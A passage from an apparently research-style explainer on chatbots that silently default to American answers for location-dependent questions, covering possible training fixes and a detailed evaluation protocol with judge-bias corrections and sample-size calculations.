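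Training a model with labels may even make its predictions slightly worse when the prompt has none. In a side experiment with a different model design, the researchers measured *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On articles with labels, the model trained with labels scored 9.33 and the one trained without them scored 9.85. On articles without labels, the model trained with labels did worse, scoring 10.45 against 9.97, though the margins of error overlap. A question from a user whose country is unknown resembles an article without labels. Developers could perhaps avoid the problem by leaving the labels off some of the training articles.

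The larger labelled model improved clearly on outside tests of opinions (8.4 points), social norms (5.1) and everyday cultural knowledge (13.5). Labels help a model sort the facts it has seen, so they mainly address selection errors.

### Training on regional text

To fill a knowledge gap, a developer can train the model further on local statutes, guidelines and official advice. Yang and colleagues trained small models on CrossLex questions, and the models then cited the law better, though perhaps only on issues close to those in the training questions.

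Mukherjee and colleagues also trained separate models from scratch, each on the same amount of news from a single continent. Every model predicted news from its own continent better than news from the others. A single model trained on labelled news from all four continents nearly matched each of these models on its own continent and outperformed them across all four combined. This favours one well-labelled model over many regional ones, at least for news. The "European" articles came only from Britain and Ireland, so the experiment can't show how training on French text would affect answers about French law.

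Regional training can also replace one silent default with another. A model tuned heavily on Indian law might start applying it to every tenancy question. That would suit an Indian legal service, but a worldwide chatbot would still assume one country for all its users.

### Preference ratings from several countries

Wang and Suresh list feedback from mostly American raters among the possible causes of the American default, but their audit can't separate it from the others.

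Hiring raters in more countries won't help much if developers take a majority vote. Suppose three Americans, a Briton and an Indian compare "The tax year ends on 31 December" with a longer reply that gives the dates for all three countries. If the Americans prefer the shorter reply and the others prefer the longer one, the reply with only the American date wins by three votes to two. If each country gets one vote, the longer reply wins by two to one. Zhang, Knox and Choi similarly keep each annotator's judgement instead of only the majority answer, though their annotators differed in how they read a question, not in where they lived.

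Raters would also need official sources to check replies against. A rater who lives in France may not know how long a landlord there can keep a deposit, and may then reward the more confident reply.

### A training set for this fault

A training set to correct silent defaults could consist of matched prompts that differ only in what they reveal about the location. Here is an untested sketch of one group of such prompts.

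| Prompt | What it reveals | Preferred reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How long can my landlord keep my deposit?" | Nothing | "Where is the flat? The limit depends on the country, and sometimes on the state." | "21 days." |
| "How long can my landlord keep my deposit? The flat is in Leeds." | The place | "In England, 10 days from when you agree the amount." | "Which country are you in?" |
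| "How long can my landlord keep my deposit? The flat is in Los Angeles." | The place | "In California, 21 days after you move out." | A list of the limits in five countries |
| "How long can my landlord keep my $900 deposit?" | A weak clue | "Where is the flat?" | "21 days." |
| "What is half of a 900 deposit?" | Nothing, and the place doesn't matter | "450." | "Which country are you in?" |

Each row blocks a shortcut that the others would allow. With only the top row, a model could learn to ask about every deposit. The Leeds and Los Angeles rows penalise that, and the sum in the bottom row keeps the model from asking a question just because it sees the word "deposit". The dollar row teaches the model that a currency many countries share isn't enough to identify the country.

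The preferred reply in the training data should depend on the stakes. For "When does the tax year end?", an answer that states which country it covers might be better than a clarifying question. For prompts about emergency numbers, the preferred reply should be a short comparison of the numbers in different countries. If the preferred reply were always a clarifying question, the model would learn to ask one even when little is at stake, such as when someone asks for the date of Mother's Day.

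The pairs can be used directly for DPO. Someone has to take each rule from an official source and record the date, because the rules change. For places whose rules the model hasn't learned, the preferred reply should say so. Otherwise the training could teach the model to produce a confident number for every country named in a prompt.

### Side effects to watch

A model can still ask too many clarifying questions after training meant to prevent this. Zhang, Knox and Choi trained systems to decide when to ask, but these systems asked a clarifying question 56% to 61% of the time and often picked the wrong user questions to clarify. Users would soon notice if a chatbot asked for their country before converting miles to kilometres, since the answer doesn't depend on it.

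A model can also easily look careful by listing many countries. Mor-Lan and colleagues found that instruction tuning already makes models list more answers, and a preference for comparisons would make them list even more. A list of twelve countries still leaves out most countries, and the reader has to search it for the one line that applies.

Teaching models to pick up clues about location can also lead them to stereotype. A model could learn to treat a Turkish name or Indian English as evidence of where someone lives, and give a tenant born in Manchester the wrong country's law. Mukherjee and colleagues warn against using location labels as a proxy for a person's identity or values. The training set could include examples in which a name or dialect is a weak clue and the preferred reply is a clarifying question.

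Fixes could make the model worse for American users. They get the right answer from the current default, so an extra question or a list of countries makes their replies slower without making them more accurate. Some could start to get wrong answers. For example, the model might apply Mexican rules to a question from a Spanish speaker in Texas. An average over all countries could hide these losses, because gains elsewhere would offset them.

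## How can the default, and a fix for it, be tested?

A small team can test a chatbot by asking it the same questions with and without a location, before and after a fix, and scoring the answers on several measures. Counting silent defaults isn't enough, because a model that replies to every message with "Which country are you in?" would have none. None of the studies described so far covers every step, so the protocol below combines their methods with some untested suggestions.

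### Grading a reply for a particular user

A grader who doesn't know where a tenant lives can't say whether "21 days" is a good answer. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) studied this problem for underspecified questions in general. They started with 3,580 questions from five collections used to compare models, and kept the 1,881 that three models agreed needed more context. Models then wrote up to ten follow-up questions for each, with possible answers. For "Is coffee good for you?", the context might be the follow-up question "Do you have hypertension?" with the answer "Yes." People who checked a sample of the follow-up questions considered about 76% of them important.

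The researchers compared three pairs of models under three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Does the model see the context? | Does the grader see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | No |
| Hidden context | No | Yes |
| Shared context | Yes | Yes |

The context changed which model people preferred. Under the standard arrangement, people preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 49% to 40%. When the models and the graders both saw the context, people preferred GPT-4o by 53% to 33%. These figures come from about 100 questions, but model judges showed the same reversal on the full set. Graders who saw the context also agreed with each other about 3 to 11 percentage points more often, although only one of the increases among human graders was statistically significant. They cited style and other surface features less often in their written reasons.

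Malaviya and colleagues also used hidden context to test which users GPT-4o's ordinary replies suit. Gemini 1.5 Pro rated the replies for different imagined users, and gave higher ratings for people in Western cultures, people with middle or high incomes, and young or middle-aged adults. This evidence is tentative because human ratings correlated only moderately with Gemini's on culture (0.53) and weakly on income (0.28), with 25 questions for each.

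Hidden context is well suited to detecting silent defaults. A grader can mark the reply "21 days" for a tenant in Los Angeles and for a tenant in Leeds, and the reply will pass only for Los Angeles. The places have to be specific. The study's question about region offers answers such as "Europe", which is too broad to determine a deposit rule.

### Five versions of each question

The team writes each question in five versions. Here they are for the tax year.

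| Version | Example | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| No location | "When does the tax year end?" | A stated scope, a short comparison or a clarifying question |
| Indirect cue | "HMRC has written to me. When does the tax year end?" | 5 April, naming the United Kingdom |
| Named country | "When does the tax year end in the United Kingdom?" | 5 April |
| Conflicting language | The named-country version, in Hindi | 5 April, in Hindi |
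| Place doesn't matter | "A 12-month period starts on 6 April. When does it end?" | 5 April |

Hindi is a good choice for the conflicting language because the three likely answers differ. A model that follows the language will give 31 March, the end of India's tax year, and one that defaults to the United States will give 31 December. French would be a poor choice because the French and American tax years both end on 31 December, so a wrong answer wouldn't show which country's tax year the model had used.

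The version that names a country needs at least two countries with different answers, as in Mukherjee and colleagues' paired questions. If the team asks about both the United Kingdom and Australia, a model that always outputs "5 April" can't pass.

### Five measures

The team needs these counts:

| Symbol | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $N$ | Place-dependent questions asked with no location |
| $D$ | Replies to them that silently answer for one place |
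| $S$ | Replies to them that answer for one place and name it |
| $N_h$ | The questions in $N$ for which the model should ask, because a wrong guess would do real harm |
| $A_h$ | Replies to those that ask where the user is |
| $N_u$ | Questions that name the place or don't depend on it |
| $A_u$ | Replies to those that ask for the place anyway |
| $K$ | Questions asked about two named countries |
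| $C$ | Those answered correctly for both countries |

The measures are then

$$\text{silent default rate} = \frac{D}{N} \qquad \text{stated scope rate} = \frac{S}{N}$$

$$\text{asking rate where needed} = \frac{A_h}{N_h} \qquad \text{needless asking rate} = \frac{A_u}{N_u}$$

$$\text{accuracy once the country is known} = \frac{C}{K}$$

The team should decide which questions belong in $N_h$ before it sees any replies. Otherwise it may be tempted to decide that the model asked whenever asking was needed.

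The next table shows how some simple strategies would score if, among the questions that give no location, the model should ask for one in half and say where its answer applies in the rest.

| Strategy | Silent default | Stated scope | Asks where needed | Asks needlessly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silently gives the American answer | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Asks for the country every time | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
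| Always gives the American answer and labels it | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always says that it depends on the country | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Asks or states its scope as appropriate | 0% | 50% | 100% | 0% | Depends on what it knows |

Three of the four bad strategies have a silent default rate of zero, so a fix that improves only this number may have replaced one fault with another. Telling a model to state the scope could leave its accuracy unchanged, and training it to ask could increase needless questions. The team should also count comparisons and general answers, which have no measure of their own here, because a fix could lower the silent default rate by making replies vaguer.

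### The second turn

A clarifying question is useful only if the model then uses the answer. To test this, the team writes a card for each simulated user that gives only a place, such as "The flat is in Leeds", and follows a fixed script:

1. Send the question with no location.
2. If the reply asks where the user or the flat is, send the sentence on the card.
3. If it asks about anything else, send "I'm not sure."
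4. If it names a place that doesn't match the card, send the sentence on the card.
5. If it silently gives an answer, stop, since a real user would have no reason to object.
6. Grade the last answer against the rule for the place on the card.

The team repeats the conversation with cards for Los Angeles and Lyon. A fixed script can't give away the right answer, as the simulated user in Zhang, Knox and Choi's experiments could. Step 4 is generous because it assumes everyone notices a stated scope.

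Comparing these results with the named-country version also shows whether a model can give the right rule but fails to use the user's reply. Such a model gets the English rule right when the first message mentions England, but wrong when England comes up only in the second.

### Wording and answer keys

Small details in a question can suggest a country. "Flat" sounds British and "apartment" sounds American, so the team could write half of the questions in each style and compare the results. Mor-Lan and colleagues report that annotators for LocQA had to avoid phrases such as "your country" and "our country" because these imply a human respondent or a particular place.

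Even a carefully checked answer key will contain mistakes, so a second person should check every answer against an official source. When three people reviewed 100 questions from Mukherjee and colleagues' test, they accepted all 50 that named the place but only 46 of the 50 that didn't.

The key should also record the date of each check and any earlier version of the rule, so that the team can tell an outdated local answer from a foreign one. If a deposit limit changes between the two halves of a test, a model that still gives the old limit could appear to have been broken by the fix. Running both halves on the same day avoids this.

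### Hidden instructions and different products

Before the test, the team should ask the model "What country am I in?" under the settings it plans to use. A developer who did this with GPT-5.5 found that turning on web search had inserted an American location. The check can miss instructions that the model doesn't reveal, so the test results apply to the company's service, and the model alone may behave differently.

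Results from a programming interface may not apply to the company's app, which can add the user's location, saved memories and its own system prompt. To test the app, the team needs a fresh account with memory turned off, and a record of the country its internet connection appears to come from. The team also needs to use the same means of access, either the app or the programming interface, before and after the fix. In the neuroradiology study, the means of access changed along with web search.

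Replies also vary between runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) checks for this by comparing two sets of replies from the same unchanged model. If the silent default rate differs by four points between them, a four-point improvement after a fix is weak evidence that the fix worked.

### Judges that share the default

Wang and Suresh labeled every reply by hand. A team that can't do this should give its model judge the answer key and the place on the user's card, because the judge can share the default of the model it grades.

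The team can also test the judge with planted replies, for example by writing an American and a British answer to each of 20 questions, with neither answer naming its country. A fair judge flags both kinds equally often. A judge that flags "5 April" but passes "31 December" shares the American default, and its scores will make the model look better than it is.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

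A simple correction uses the judge's precision and recall:

$$\text{true rate} \approx \text{flagged rate} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

Multiplying by precision removes false alarms, and dividing by recall adds back the cases that the judge missed. In WildSEEK, the judge flagged 9.3% of replies for US bias without search, if factual and analytical questions count equally. With the headline precision of 0.87 and recall of 0.75, the true rate would be

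$$9.3\% \times \frac{0.87}{0.75} \approx 10.8\%$$

This assumes that the two overall values hold for US bias. With the values for US bias alone, 0.72 and 0.82, the estimate falls to 8.2%.

Even those values probably don't fit the formula. Ceron and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.85 alongside them, and the F1 score for a single label always lies between its precision and recall. The published precision and recall therefore seem to be averages over the "biased" and "unbiased" verdicts. They match a sample of 31 answers in which people found 5 biased ones and the judge flagged 8, including 4 of those 5. If so, precision on biased answers was 4/8, recall was 4/5, and the estimate is

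$$9.3\% \times \frac{0.5}{0.8} \approx 5.8\%$$

A recall estimated from five answers is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 38% to 96%. It is therefore useful to label enough replies by hand to narrow that interval, and to report the judge's performance on the faulty ones separately.

Precision also changes when the fault becomes rarer, which is exactly what a fix is meant to achieve. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that avoids this problem:

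$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\hat{p} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the share of replies flagged, $q_1$ is the share of faulty replies that the judge flags, and $q_0$ is the share of acceptable replies that it passes. Suppose $q_1$ is 0.80, $q_0$ is 0.95, and a fix lowers the true silent default rate from 20% to 10%.

| | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 20% | 10% |
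| Flagged by the judge | 20% | 12.5% |
| Corrected with the precision measured before the fix | 20% | 12.5% |
| Corrected with $q_0$ and $q_1$ | 20% | 10% |

In this example, the judge's precision falls from 80% to 64%, so a correction that still uses 80% underestimates the improvement by a quarter.

The formula works only if the judge's error rates are the same before and after the fix, and they may not be. For example, a fix that adds scope statements could make replies easier to grade. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured a judge's quality as $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, which is 0 for random verdicts and 1 for perfect ones. On biology questions, the same judge scored 0.09 on answers from one model and 0.38 on answers from another. Using one set of error rates for both models can even lead to a confident conclusion that the better model is worse. The team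 should therefore label separate samples of replies from before and after the fix.

In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a judge needed about 200 human labels to give a 95% interval narrower than 10 percentage points. They also found that, on a popular chatbot comparison, none of seven judges did better than using the same number of human labels to grade replies directly. If a test has only a few hundred replies, a small team may do best to grade them all by hand.

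### How many questions the test needs

Suppose the team wants to detect a fall in the silent default rate from 20% to 10%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. With separate questions before and after the fix, each group needs

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

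where $p_1 = 0.20$, $p_2 = 0.10$ and $\bar{p}$ is their average, 0.15. The result is about 199 independent questions per group. A fall from 10% to 5% would need about 435, because smaller differences are harder to detect.

The judge's mistakes also increase the number of questions needed. With the judge in the table above, the flagged rate falls only from 20% to 12.5%, and detecting that drop takes about 380 questions per group. Careful grading by hand can therefore almost halve the number of questions.

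Asking the same questions before and after the fix also reduces the number of questions needed, because some questions produce silent defaults in almost any model. The team then looks only at the questions whose result changed. If the fix removes the silent default on 12% of questions and introduces one on 2%, the rate still falls by 10 points, but about 108 questions are enough. Reusing the questions would not reduce the number needed if the results before and after were unrelated.

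Different versions of a question don't count as independent questions. If a model silently assumes the United States when asked about a deposit, it will probably do so when the team rewords the question. For groups of $m$ similar prompts whose results have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number is

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With 40 questions in five wordings each and a correlation of 0.5 between results for the same question, the 200 prompts provide only about as much information as 67 independent ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes a mathematics test with 250 questions, each in ten languages. Treating all 2,500 versions as independent made the standard error, a measure of uncertainty, 1.88 times too small, so the test was about as informative as 700 independent questions. To calculate the uncertainty correctly, the team can repeatedly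 draw random samples of questions, keeping all versions of each question together.

Getting several replies to each prompt reduces random variation but doesn't replace adding more questions. In an example by Miller, getting two replies per prompt instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and no number of replies can cut it by more than two thirds. He advises against lowering the temperature to make replies more consistent, since that changes the behaviour being tested.

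A small team can run a test with 200 questions. With two countries in the named version, each question has six prompts, so running the test before and after the fix produces 2,400 replies in total. One person labelled slightly more than that for Wang and Suresh. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free Python library that can calculate the sample size, make the paired comparison and resample whole questions. The library can also correct for multiple comparisons, which matters when a team tries several fixes on five measures, because a measure may appear to improve by luck.

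A small test can easily miss an increase in needless questions, so a result of "no significant increase" doesn't show that a fix is harmless. Reporting the largest increase that the data still allow is more informative. For example, a model that asks no needless questions in 200 independent tries could still have a true rate as high as about 1.5%.
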